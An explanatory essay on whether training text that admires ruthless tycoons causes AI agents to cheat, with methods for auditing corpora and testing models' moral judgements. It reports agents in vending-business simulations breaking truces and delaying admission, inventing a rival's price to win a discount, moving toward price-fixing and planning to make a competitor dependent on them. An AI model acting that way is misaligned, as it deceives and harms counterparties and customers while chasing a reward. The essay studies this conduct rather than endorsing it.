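# Whether pretraining text teaches language models to admire ruthless winners

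## The claim and what it would take to show it

In July 2026 the testing company Andon Labs published the results of a contest in which AI agents ran rival vending machines for a simulated year. According to Miranda's *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (2026), one agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, promised a competitor that their pact would last the whole year, quietly broke it twelve days later and waited a week before admitting it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports eleven broken truces across all runs for Opus 5, two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

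An agent is a language model that takes a long series of actions with tools, such as sending emails, setting prices and placing orders. Language models learn mostly from text, chiefly web pages and books. Some of that text is about tycoons who misled their investors, squeezed their suppliers and died rich, and some of it admires them. The question is whether Opus 5 learned to break a truce from stories like these.

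The answer matters to anyone who builds or buys agents, because the remedy depends on the cause. If admiring text is the cause, developers can change the text. But there are other possible causes, including the test's own instructions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* prints the instructions for the single-player version, which tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A model might cut corners under that instruction even if it had never read about a tycoon.

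### How a model gets its habits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus, as Anthropic's *persona selection model* post explains for general readers. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training lowers a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Suppose the corpus holds a hundred passages in which a man cheats his partners and keeps the company, and that seventy of the authors go on to praise him while thirty condemn him. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is then 70% praise and 30% blame. Real models generalise across passages that differ in many ways, so their predictions won't match these proportions exactly, but training pushes them in this direction. A model that has learned the 70% has learned a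 fact about authors, but it will also produce praise about seven times in ten when it continues such a passage, which is why people are tempted to say that it admires the man.

Midtraining continues the same word prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and then 50 billion in midtraining. The two stages together produce a base model, which continues text in whatever voice the text sets up and has no settled character of its own.

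Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Part of it uses examples. Tice and colleagues trained on about 2.15 million conversations, and then on 270,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Another part, reinforcement learning, uses rewards. The model attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can produce bad habits without any influence from the pretraining corpus. If the score counts only money saved, and lying to a supplier saves money, training makes the model more likely to lie.

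How pretraining and post-training fit together is partly a matter of theory. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, the characters learned in pretraining include ruthless tycoons, and for the claim to hold, some of their traits must carry over to the Assistant.

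### Knowing, approving and acting

"Admire" can mean at least three things. A model can learn how ruthless people win, for instance which lies a supplier will believe. It can judge such people favourably when asked about them. Or it can act like them when it has something to gain.

Suppose three people use the same language model. The first asks for a scene in which a coffee importer beats a rival by making up a cheaper bid, and the model writes a good one. The second asks what it thinks of the importer, and it calls the trick dishonest. The third, a café owner, puts it in charge of buying beans, and it cites only prices that suppliers have really offered. This model knows a great deal about ruthless winners but does not admire them. Similarly, a crime writer has to be able to think like a swindler to write good books, but nobody infers from those books that the writer swindles.

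*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) shows how easily recognizing approval can be mistaken for sharing it. The paper cites an evaluation of ChatGPT and similar models on thirteen sentiment tasks drawn from twenty-six datasets. Without special training, the models came close to purpose-built systems at telling positive writing from negative. The paper concludes that models have absorbed the ways authors signal approval, disapproval and unease. They have, but the evaluation tested whether models recognize these attitudes, not whether they share them. A reader can tell that a profile of a founder is fawning without agreeing with it.

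*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that knowledge and values separate this cleanly in a language model. It argues that writers mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that learns the patterns in their text learns the values along with the facts. This seems plausible as an account of a model's default tone, but the argument is based on how people write and has no measurements to support it. If most readers dislike cheats, it also counts against the tycoon theory, because text that suits those readers should teach a model to dislike cheats too.

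A model's conduct can also differ from what it knows about right and wrong. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. This does not prove that the model disapproved of what it did, since a model can cite a law without endorsing it. But it is a good reason not to rely on a model's answers to ethics questions to predict how it will run a shop.

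### Tough bargaining and ruthless bargaining

Some hard bargaining is fair, so a test that counts all of it as ruthless will overcount ruthlessness. A buyer who would pay up to $1.30 for a can of soda can fairly open at 80 cents or decline to say how high she would go. But if she writes that another wholesaler has quoted her a dollar when nobody has, she is lying.

Lawyers, who bargain for a living, have written conventions on this. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the rule's official commentary, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what it would settle for ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. The 80-cent opening falls under this exception. Keeping quiet about the limit is covered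 by another comment on the rule, cited in a continuing-education paper from the University of Texas School of Law, under which a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side.

The imaginary dollar quote is different because whether a wholesaler made that offer is a question of fact. The seller usually cannot check it, and the buyer wants the seller to rely on it. Andon Labs draws the same line when it judges its agents in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026): asking for a low price is normal negotiation, but using an invented price history as leverage is lying. In one case almost identical to the buyer's, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had requested and the current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

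A buyer who says "I can't go above a dollar" when she can is an awkward case between the silence and the invented quote. Her statement is false, but the bar association's Formal Opinion 06-439, as summarized by the legal site Ezel, treats understating one's bottom line as conventional puffing. The convention holds because both sides expect it. The opinion binds lawyers and wasn't written for vending-machine agents, so a careful tester would probably count false bottom lines separately and let readers decide how to judge them.

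The other difficulty is showing intent, because language models often misremember prices, and a wrong figure in an email may be an honest mistake. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule will miss some lies, but that is better than counting mistakes as lies if the question is whether a model deceives at all.

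The same distinction applies outside bargaining. Undercutting a rival is hard competition, but agreeing with the rival to keep prices up is collusion, and customers pay for it. Supplying a competitor with stock is ordinary trade. But in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which is closer to coercion. The broken truces of July 2026 are hard to score because many of them appear to have been price pacts. An honest competitor would not have offered such a pact, and breaking it can leave customers better off, but lying to the other party about it is still ruthless. A simple count of broken truces doesn't separate the collusion from the deception.

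### Four links

The claim that text about tycoons explains conduct like this requires four things to be true: the pretraining corpus praises ruthless winners, the model takes on that approval, the approval survives post-training, and it changes what the model does in competition. Confidence in the whole claim should therefore be lower than confidence in any one part. Someone who thought each part 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole claim at about 24% (0.7⁴).

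To test whether pretraining text praises ruthless winners, a researcher could draw passages about successful people from a corpus and record how each person won and how the author judged it. If authors condemn the liars and bullies at least as often as they praise them, this part of the claim fails. It also fails if authors praise honest and ruthless winners equally for the same success, because the praise is then for winning rather than for ruthlessness. Much business writing separates the two, as when a biographer loves the product but deplores how the founder treated his partners. The count should cover the text that developers used after filtering, but the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their corpora.

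Testing whether a model learns approval from text requires comparing two models, not just questioning one. Their training text should differ only in how much praise of ruthless winners it contains. Both models then judge pairs of stories that differ only in how the hero won. If their verdicts are the same, the extra praise had no effect and the claim fails.

A base model's verdict on a ruthless winner depends on the persona its prompt gives it. Tice and colleagues address a similar problem with the idea of an "alignment prior", the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. For ruthless winners, the equivalent would be the spread of favourable and unfavourable verdicts that a base model gives as, say, the manager of a business. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. *Large language models underrepresent malice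 and overreport virtue* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted this activity along a direction separating competitive from prosocial text. The shift moved the model's rating of competitive motives but hardly changed its rating of a prosocial one. A similar method could help show whether extra training text had changed something inside a model that doesn't show in its polite answers.

To test whether the approval survives post-training, researchers would give both models identical post-training and compare their verdicts again. If the gap closes, the approval did not last. Tice and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text about AI systems, and the effects shrank but persisted. However, their post-training used examples and preferred answers, without the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train current agents. One commenter on *the persona selection model* worries about the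 effect of that training, citing a forecast in which reinforcement learning grows until it distorts the character that pretraining supplied.

Other evidence on whether leanings from pretraining survive post-training is mixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared two families of small models, Llama and Gemma, on 82 nouns that psychologists sort into agency (roughly, achievement and power) and communion (warmth and cooperation). In positive contexts, Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma the communion words. The pattern held in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and also in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. This suggests that a leaning could survive post-training because the reward model may have the same leaning. But preferring words for achievement is very different from approving of cheats, and Llama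 and Gemma differ in much besides their pretraining text. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), by contrast, found that post-training for general helpfulness can reduce compassion for animals that midtraining had instilled, and that standard helpfulness and safety tests do not detect the loss. A similar reduction in approval of ruthless winners would be welcome, but a developer relying on the standard tests might not know whether it had happened.

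Conduct is the last link and the one that buyers of agents care about. To test it, the two models run the same business under the same instructions, and the researcher counts invented quotes, broken agreements and price-fixing deals. Equal counts would refute the link, unless the instructions push so hard toward profit that both models cheat at every opportunity, which would hide any real difference between them. The test should therefore use mild instructions as well as harsh ones. A difference in toughness alone, such as lower opening offers, would not support the claim.

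Breaking the chain would not fully rule out the text as a cause, because a model can learn a tactic from text without approving of it. A model trained on many accounts of sharp negotiation has learned that an invented quote gets results. Told to maximise its bank balance, it may use the trick without admiring the people who used it in those accounts. In that case, developers who removed all praise from the corpus but kept the accounts of how the trick works would see no change in how their agent bargains.

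## What the training text says about ruthless winners

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often writers in a pretraining corpus praise ruthless winners. People who feel sure of the answer are usually relying on memory, and some remember fawning profiles of founders while others remember the villains in Dickens.

Researchers have audited open corpora for other things, though. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text leans left or right. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measures storytelling, including how central conflict is to a passage, but not who wins or what the narrator thinks of the winner. The two papers' methods cover most of what an audit of how text portrays ruthless winners would need.

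### Building the audit

To compare training text with what a model learned from it, an auditor needs an open corpus and an open model trained on it. Dolma is a good choice. It holds three trillion tokens from web pages, news, books, encyclopedias and social media, and *Dolma* (2024) describes training a small model, OLMo-1B, on it. FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, is another candidate. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) sorted a sample of 15 million FineWeb documents by topic, and finance and business was the largest topic, at 9.1%.

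Sampling after filtering matters because quality filters change the mix of topics. In the web corpus that *Organize the Web* (2025) analysed, the FineWeb-Edu filter reduces the share of finance and business text from 7.5% to 3.7% and raises the share of literature from 4.9% to 5.9%. If business writers admire ruthless winners and novelists condemn them, that filter alone could change the result.

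To classify each passage, a reader records who is competing, by what means, who wins and how the narrator judges the winner. Suppose a biographer describes how a hotel owner bought a building after falsely telling the only other bidder that he had withdrawn his own bid, and calls this a masterstroke. The reader would record the means as a lie, the winner as the owner and the narrator's judgment as praise. If the owner's brother calls it a masterstroke and the biographer doesn't comment, the narrator's judgment is neutral. Passages about honest winners need the same labels for comparison.

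Passage length also matters. Johnson and colleagues drew about 51 million passages of three sentences each. Three sentences are enough to spot a conflict, but a biographer may describe a trick and not judge it until many chapters later. Ceron and colleagues classified documents instead, which is probably better here, although a long book can contain several verdicts.

They also sampled at random, taking half a million documents from Dolma 3, a later version of the corpus. Random sampling is inefficient for rare content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when it measures rule-breaking posts. Pinterest uses a model to score every post and gives likely violations a higher chance of selection. It then corrects for this in the final estimate,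 so a post with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. Pinterest also weights posts by how many people saw them. A corpus audit could similarly weight each document by how many times it was used in training, since developers repeat some sources.

At least two people should label some of the same passages, to check that they understand the category in the same way. Agreement on judgements like these is often only moderate. Two annotators labelled 200 Dolma documents for Ceron and colleagues, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 on environmental protection but 0.48 on financial policy. A classifier trained on two careful readers' labels can't resolve whether a biographer admires a lie if the readers themselves can't agree.

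A small set of hand labels can support a much larger count. Johnson and colleagues hand-labelled 400 passages and used them to check a language model's labels. They then used about 25,000 passages labelled by that model to train two small classifiers, which labelled 13 million.

### Correcting the count

The classifier will make mistakes, so its raw count needs correcting. In an invented example, it flags 200 of 100,000 passages as describing a ruthless winner. Readers check the flagged passages and find that 60% really do (the classifier's precision). A separate check shows that it catches 50% of the real cases (its recall). The flagged passages therefore include 200 × 0.6 = 120 real cases, and since these are half of the total, the true number is about 120 / 0.5 = 240.

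| Invented example | Ruthless winner | No ruthless winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 99,680 | 99,800 |
| Total | 240 | 99,760 | 100,000 |

Now suppose that in the 120 real cases among the flagged passages, the narrator praises the winner in 48 (40%), condemns him in 42 and takes no side in 30. If the 120 missed cases are similar, narrators praise about 96 of the 240 ruthless winners. But the missed cases may differ. For example, a classifier trained mainly on flattering profiles will find more of them and miss bitter forum posts. If narrators praise only 20% of the missed winners, the total falls to 72, or 30% of all 240. If they praise 60%, it rises to 120, or 50%.

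The auditor therefore has to look for the cases the classifier missed. These 120 cases are scattered among 99,800 passages, so she would have to read about 10,000 passages to find a dozen. Pinterest's weighted sampling would help a lot.

False alarms cause trouble of their own when the category is rare. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags only 80 of 99,760 passages, or 0.08%, and yet 40% of its flags are wrong. Dobi and colleagues recommend a correction that uses this false-positive rate instead of precision:

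true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.2% − 0.08%) / (50% − 0.08%), or about 0.24%, which is 240 passages again. The formula is more useful when the auditor moves to new text, because precision depends on how common the category is. Suppose a second corpus has half as many ruthless winners, 120 in 100,000 passages. The same classifier would flag 60 of them, along with about 80 false alarms. Reusing the old precision of 60% gives an estimate of 140 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 168, which is 40% too high, while the formula gives 120. The formula still assumes that the classifier's recall and false-positive rate are the same in the new text, which they may not be.

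A model can also get a total right while mislabelling many of the individual texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports on a language model that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly matching the true rate. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the errors cancelled out. A model that labels narrators' verdicts could likewise count the right number of approving ones if it mistook sarcasm for praise about as often as it mistook dry admiration for neutrality.

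Counting names or phrases would take much less work, but a mention isn't necessarily praise. Bernie Madoff's name is all over the web, and few of the people who wrote it admire him. The phrase "crushed the competition" may describe a company in a price war or a school swimming team that won a meet.

### Who gets a book

Publishers bring out books about people who won. Suppose that 1,000 founders cheat and 1,000 don't, that 20 of the cheats and 40 of the honest founders get rich, and that each of those 60 gets a book. A third of the books are about cheats, and none is about the 980 who cheated and failed. A reader might conclude that cheating is a common way to get rich, although in this invented example it halves the chance.

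Survivorship bias affects how winners are judged as well as which facts are recorded. A tycoon can give a friendly biographer access to his papers, while the supplier he bankrupted rarely finds a publisher. The web partly makes up for this, because a ruined supplier can write a blog post or an angry review. Johnson and colleagues found that personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections score high for telling events from one person's point of view. News reports of fraud trials also cover some of the cheats who failed.

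The auditor shouldn't correct for the missing books, although a historian studying whether cheating leads to success would have to, because the model learns from the books that exist and their skew is part of what she is measuring. The skew does give her a reason to add a label for whether the passage presents the ruthless act as the cause of the success, since an author who hates a tycoon can still teach a model that his tricks work.

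### Praise in business writing, blame in fiction

Praise for ruthlessness is easy to find in strategy manuals. Robert Greene's bestseller *The 48 Laws of Power* (1998) tells readers to conceal their intentions and crush their enemies totally, and illustrates this with stories of people who did. Hustle writing on blogs and social media often has a similar tone, and anyone who writes a memoir of their own success has a reason to present an old deception as cleverness. But business writers have also attacked ruthless winners. In *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904), Ida Tarbell admired how well John D. Rockefeller's company was run but condemned the secret railroad rebates that helped it beat its rivals. No one seems to have measured which kind of business writing is more common in a corpus.

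At least one good study covers fiction. In *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), John Johnson, Joseph Carroll, Jonathan Gottschall and Daniel Kruger asked several hundred readers to rate characters from 201 British novels, mostly Victorian. Readers disliked the antagonists, whom they saw as driven mainly by a desire for dominance, and liked the protagonists, whom they saw as cooperative. Some of this fiction is probably in Dolma, since one of Dolma's sources is Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. But the study covers only well-known novels from one country and period, and it measured readers' reactions, which may differ from the narrator's view.

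Villains in Victorian fiction also tend to lose. Augustus Melmotte, the swindling financier in Anthony Trollope's *The Way We Live Now*, kills himself when his schemes collapse. The audit should record ruthless losers as well, because a count of only ruthless winners would leave Melmotte out even though his story shows where ruthlessness can lead.

Outright villains may be a poor guide to how text treats ruthless winners. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) sorted a large collection of role-play characters into four moral levels. Only 2.6% were villains, but 27.5% were in the next-worst level, where many ruthless business people would probably fall.

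Audits of the text's political leaning offer weaker evidence. Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Dolma 3, and 2.55 in the Pile, an older open corpus. Left-leaning text is perhaps less likely to glorify tycoons. But only about 6% of the Dolma 3 documents leaned either way, and a person's views on taxes are a poor guide to whether they would excuse a lie.

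The same study found that stances in the training data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it across eight policy issues (an average of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The researchers point out that this doesn't show causation. Stances in the four pretraining datasets they examined also correlate even more closely with one another (0.96), so a model's stances would probably correlate well even with a dataset it wasn't trained on, which weakens the evidence further.

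*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already distinguished five kinds of moral concern before any post-training. Their training text must therefore contain plenty of moral language, but the finding doesn't show whether its writers admire or condemn tycoons.

On this evidence, authors in a typical corpus probably condemn ruthless winners more often than they praise them, but nobody should be confident of this. The overall ratio may not be the most important number. An agent told to maximise the bank balance of a vending business is in a context closer to business advice than to a Trollope novel, so a small amount of admiring business writing could influence it more than a large amount of disapproving fiction.

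The audit should therefore report business writing and fiction separately, but classifiers tend to distort comparisons between kinds of text. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example in which a value appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% in news. A classifier with 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would report 11.3% and 7.7%, shrinking the gap from 8 points to 3.6.

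The correction formula restores the gap if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups of text. In the study's real data the rates differed, and the corrected counts exaggerated some differences as much as 3.9-fold. A better remedy is to hand-label documents from each group and use them to correct that group's estimate. For the clearest differences, about 20 labeled documents per group were enough to improve on uncorrected counts. Ruthless winners are so rare that 20 random documents would usually contain none, so the auditor would need many more documents or a weighted sample.

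### Searching for the text behind an answer

Other tools start from a model's output and look for the training text it came from. The simplest ones search for exact words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase side by side, so the engine can count them in the 1.4-trillion-token RedPajama corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average.

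Liu, Blanton and colleagues built OLMoTrace on this engine to automate the searching (*OLMoTrace*, 2025). It takes an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer. For an average answer, this takes about 4.5 seconds across 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

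Suppose an OLMo agent falsely tells a wholesaler that "another supplier has offered us a lower price", and OLMoTrace finds the sentence in a negotiation guide. The match proves that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the guide caused the lie, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes. Honest buyers write the same sentence when it is true, and the model could have put it together from thousands of ordinary emails.

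The lack of a match proves little either, because a model can learn an idea from a text and express it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than another method did, because each renamed variable broke the match.

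Even a large number of matches can mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found that 96.4% of the documents retrieved for its English answers came from pretraining. This is weak evidence that pretraining text shapes moral judgement, because about 97% of the model's training documents are from pretraining, by Liu and colleagues' figures, and a random draw would give nearly the same result. Post-training supplied 2.8% of the matches but only about 0.05% of the documents, so its share of the matches was roughly fifty times its share of the training data. Some of that difference is to be expected, since post-training examples are written in the style of the model's answers.

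Influence functions aim at causes more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers removed one training passage and trained the model again. The usual formula is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(passage)

Here L is the penalty for predicting a text badly, and ∇L (the gradient) is how that penalty changes with each of the model's weights. A passage gets a high score if training on it and training on the answer would change the weights in similar directions. H adjusts for how sharply the average training penalty curves in each direction. H is too big to compute exactly for a large language model, so researchers approximate it.

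In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether these scores pick out the right text. They trained small models with and without sentences of a certain kind, confirmed that the models needed those sentences to learn a grammatical pattern or a fact, and then looked at which sentences scored highest. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives like "the boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found perfectly, and at most 35% for facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top-ranked sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two places.

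A model's approval of ruthless winners would probably be harder to trace to its training text than a fact. The model would pick up that approval from the tone of many texts, if at all, whereas the test by Sindlinger and colleagues used patterns that depend on particular sentences. A search for the source of a model's praise for a tycoon might return only pages that mention tycoons. Different tracing methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete picture.

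A technique from Sindlinger and colleagues' test could reduce the problem. They compared each passage's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. An auditor could write two endings to the same story, one that praises the cheat and one that condemns him, and look for passages with more influence on the ending that praises him. Passages that only mention tycoons should affect both endings about equally and be filtered out. To test whether the remaining passages matter, she would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether its verdict on the cheat changes.

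## Whether models say they approve of ruthless winners

Few developers publish their training text, but anyone can ask a model to judge a person who cheated and won. One question isn't enough, because a model that calls a ruthless tycoon admirable may be responding to the tycoon's success rather than the ruthlessness. A tester has to vary both to separate their effects.

### Four versions of one story

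Suppose Dana runs a catering firm and is bidding for a hospital contract. In the ruthless version, she lies to the hospital that her main rival has failed a hygiene inspection. In the fair version, she truthfully tells it that her own firm passed with top marks. Each version has one ending where Dana wins the contract and one where she loses it, which makes four stories. The model rates how admirable Dana is from 1 to 7, in a fresh conversation for each story.

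| Invented ratings | Dana won | Dana lost | Credit for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Fair | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

If a model has learned to admire ruthless winners in particular, winning should raise its rating of the ruthless Dana by more than its rating of the fair one. The number to calculate is the extra credit that winning gives to the ruthless:

(ruthless won − ruthless lost) − (fair won − fair lost)

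With the invented ratings, this is (4.1 − 2.6) − (6.2 − 5.6) = 0.9. The model rates both the fair winner and the fair loser above the ruthless winner, but lying lowers Dana's rating less when she wins. A result of zero would mean that winning helps her rating equally whether or not she lies, and a negative result would mean that it helps less when she lies.

A successful lie may also do more harm than a failed one, which would lower the ruthless winner's rating and hide some admiration. The tester can prevent this by having the rival lose the contract in all four stories, with a third firm getting it whenever Dana doesn't. Part of the 0.9 may come from the scale's upper limit, since the fair Dana already scores 5.6 when she loses and winning has little room to raise her rating. The tester can instead ask whether Dana is admirable, yes or no, and measure the odds of a yes, which have no upper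 limit.

The stories must match in everything except whether Dana wins, since small changes in wording can change a model's verdict. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding positive emotions to a story made models judge the same act more acceptable, and that adding emotions reversed up to 20% of verdicts. The version in which Dana wins therefore shouldn't describe her as proud. Her name and pronouns should also stay the same, because *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that these alone can change whether a model calls an act fair. The answer labels should match too, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, got different judgements when they changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

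The remedy is to write many sets of four stories, in different sectors and languages, and paraphrase each story. Suppose the extra credit varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 sets, the standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15, so an average of 0.9 would be clearly above zero. Asking about the same four stories 100 times would be much less useful, because models often give the same answer each time. In one experiment described below, GPT-4 put the chance of an accident at 50% in all 99 of its usable answers.

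Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a separate rating of Dana's skill, since a model might use "admirable" to mean competent. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. The second is a version in which the user is Dana and wants approval. If a model praises the lie only in that version, it is probably flattering the user. *The Company You Keep* (2026) uses this design with users who describe their own manipulative behaviour, some of it at work.

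### Credit for good luck

It would not be surprising if models gave some credit for winning, because people judge decisions partly by how they turn out, a tendency called outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked a panel of over 2,000 people about a doctor who went ahead with a risky heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the successful operation had the higher risk of death (8% instead of 2%). Similarly, *Moral luck in investment contexts* found that people consider unprofitable investments less moral.

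Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, found a stronger outcome bias in language models than in people. They gave four models stories in which someone took a risk that ended either harmlessly or badly, and asked questions such as how negligent the person was and how much blame they deserved. Among people, the largest effect of the ending was 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The fourth model, Gemini Pro, gave few usable answers.

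These figures overstate the difference between models and people. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect size. That alone would raise an effect of 0.83 to about 1.5, which could explain the weakest effects in the models but not effects of 4 or 5.

Almeida and colleagues also showed both endings side by side. People who see both mostly stop holding bad luck against someone, except when they assign blame and punishment. GPT-4 followed the same pattern, but most of the effects grew in Llama 2. Matched stories should therefore be presented in separate conversations, so that the model can't compare the endings and correct for them.

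The models in that experiment are now old, but more recent models also seem to show exaggerated biases, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

Published tests that vary both the person's methods and the outcome are hard to find. The experiments above change how a story ends but not whether the person behaved ruthlessly, and most of them measure blame for a bad result rather than admiration for a good one. They suggest that models will give winners some credit, but they don't show that ruthless winners get more of it than fair ones. Credit that both receive equally cancels out in the formula.

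### Ratings of real people

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) measured how favourably 19 models describe 3,991 real people, mostly politicians, in up to six languages. The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, without mentioning approval. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a direct question, and less likely to prompt a socially desirable answer. But the same model writes and grades the description, so a model that usually writes in a flattering tone may grade that tone as neutral.

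The descriptions differed by language and by the region where the developer was based. Prompts in Russian produced relatively favourable descriptions of people whom Buyl and colleagues had tagged as involved in corruption, but models built in Russia described them relatively unfavourably. Both results are comparisons with other languages or regions, so they don't show whether any model approves of corrupt politicians. The researchers did not try to identify the causes of these differences.

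Authoritarian rulers are closer to the ruthless winners in the claim, since many hold power by jailing their opponents. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries and scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). In both English and Mandarin, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones, but the gap was usually smaller in Mandarin. For one small model, Ministral-8B, the average for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.21 in English to 0.28 in Mandarin, so testing it in only one language would have been misleading.

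In the same study, researchers asked the models for role models of 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and 35.9% of those were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. In Mandarin, the authoritarian share was 42.0%. This could reflect admiration, or the models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous person from that country. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political names were authoritarian, as one would expect if the models were listing prominent people. When the researchers defined a role model as someone who benefits others, the models named fewer authoritarians but still some, so fame probably explains only part of the result.

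*AuAu* (2026) objects that questions about leaders and role models measure associations with political figures rather than authoritarian behaviour in a model's writing. Its own tests still found substantial authoritarian tendencies in all 17 models. A simple authoritarian instruction greatly strengthened these tendencies, and only two models resisted it.

Models readily condemn some powerful people. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a user complained that history judges the Nazis too harshly. GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemma gave the strongest condemnation on the scale at every turn, and no model's answer fell below the midpoint. But this is an easy case, because nearly everyone condemns the Nazis and they lost. A harder test would be to ask about a tycoon who lied to his investors and died rich.

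### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists measure a related trait in people, Machiavellianism, which combines manipulation and lying with a focus on long-term gain. Together with narcissism and psychopathy, it makes up the "Dark Triad". A common questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". An honest negotiator could also agree with another of its Machiavellianism items, "It's not wise to tell your secrets".

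This questionnaire has several problems as a test for models. Its items are public, and papers such as *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reprint them, so a model may have seen both the statements and what they measure. Models may also refuse to answer. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), eight models refused nearly half the questions on tests written for people, and their scores were not robust to small changes in the prompt.

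That paper introduced a replacement called TRAIT, which describes about 1,000 situations for each trait and offers four responses to each situation. Two of the responses fit a person high in the trait, and the score is the percentage of situations in which the model prefers one of those two. This is better than asking a model to describe itself, but the setting still strongly affects the score.

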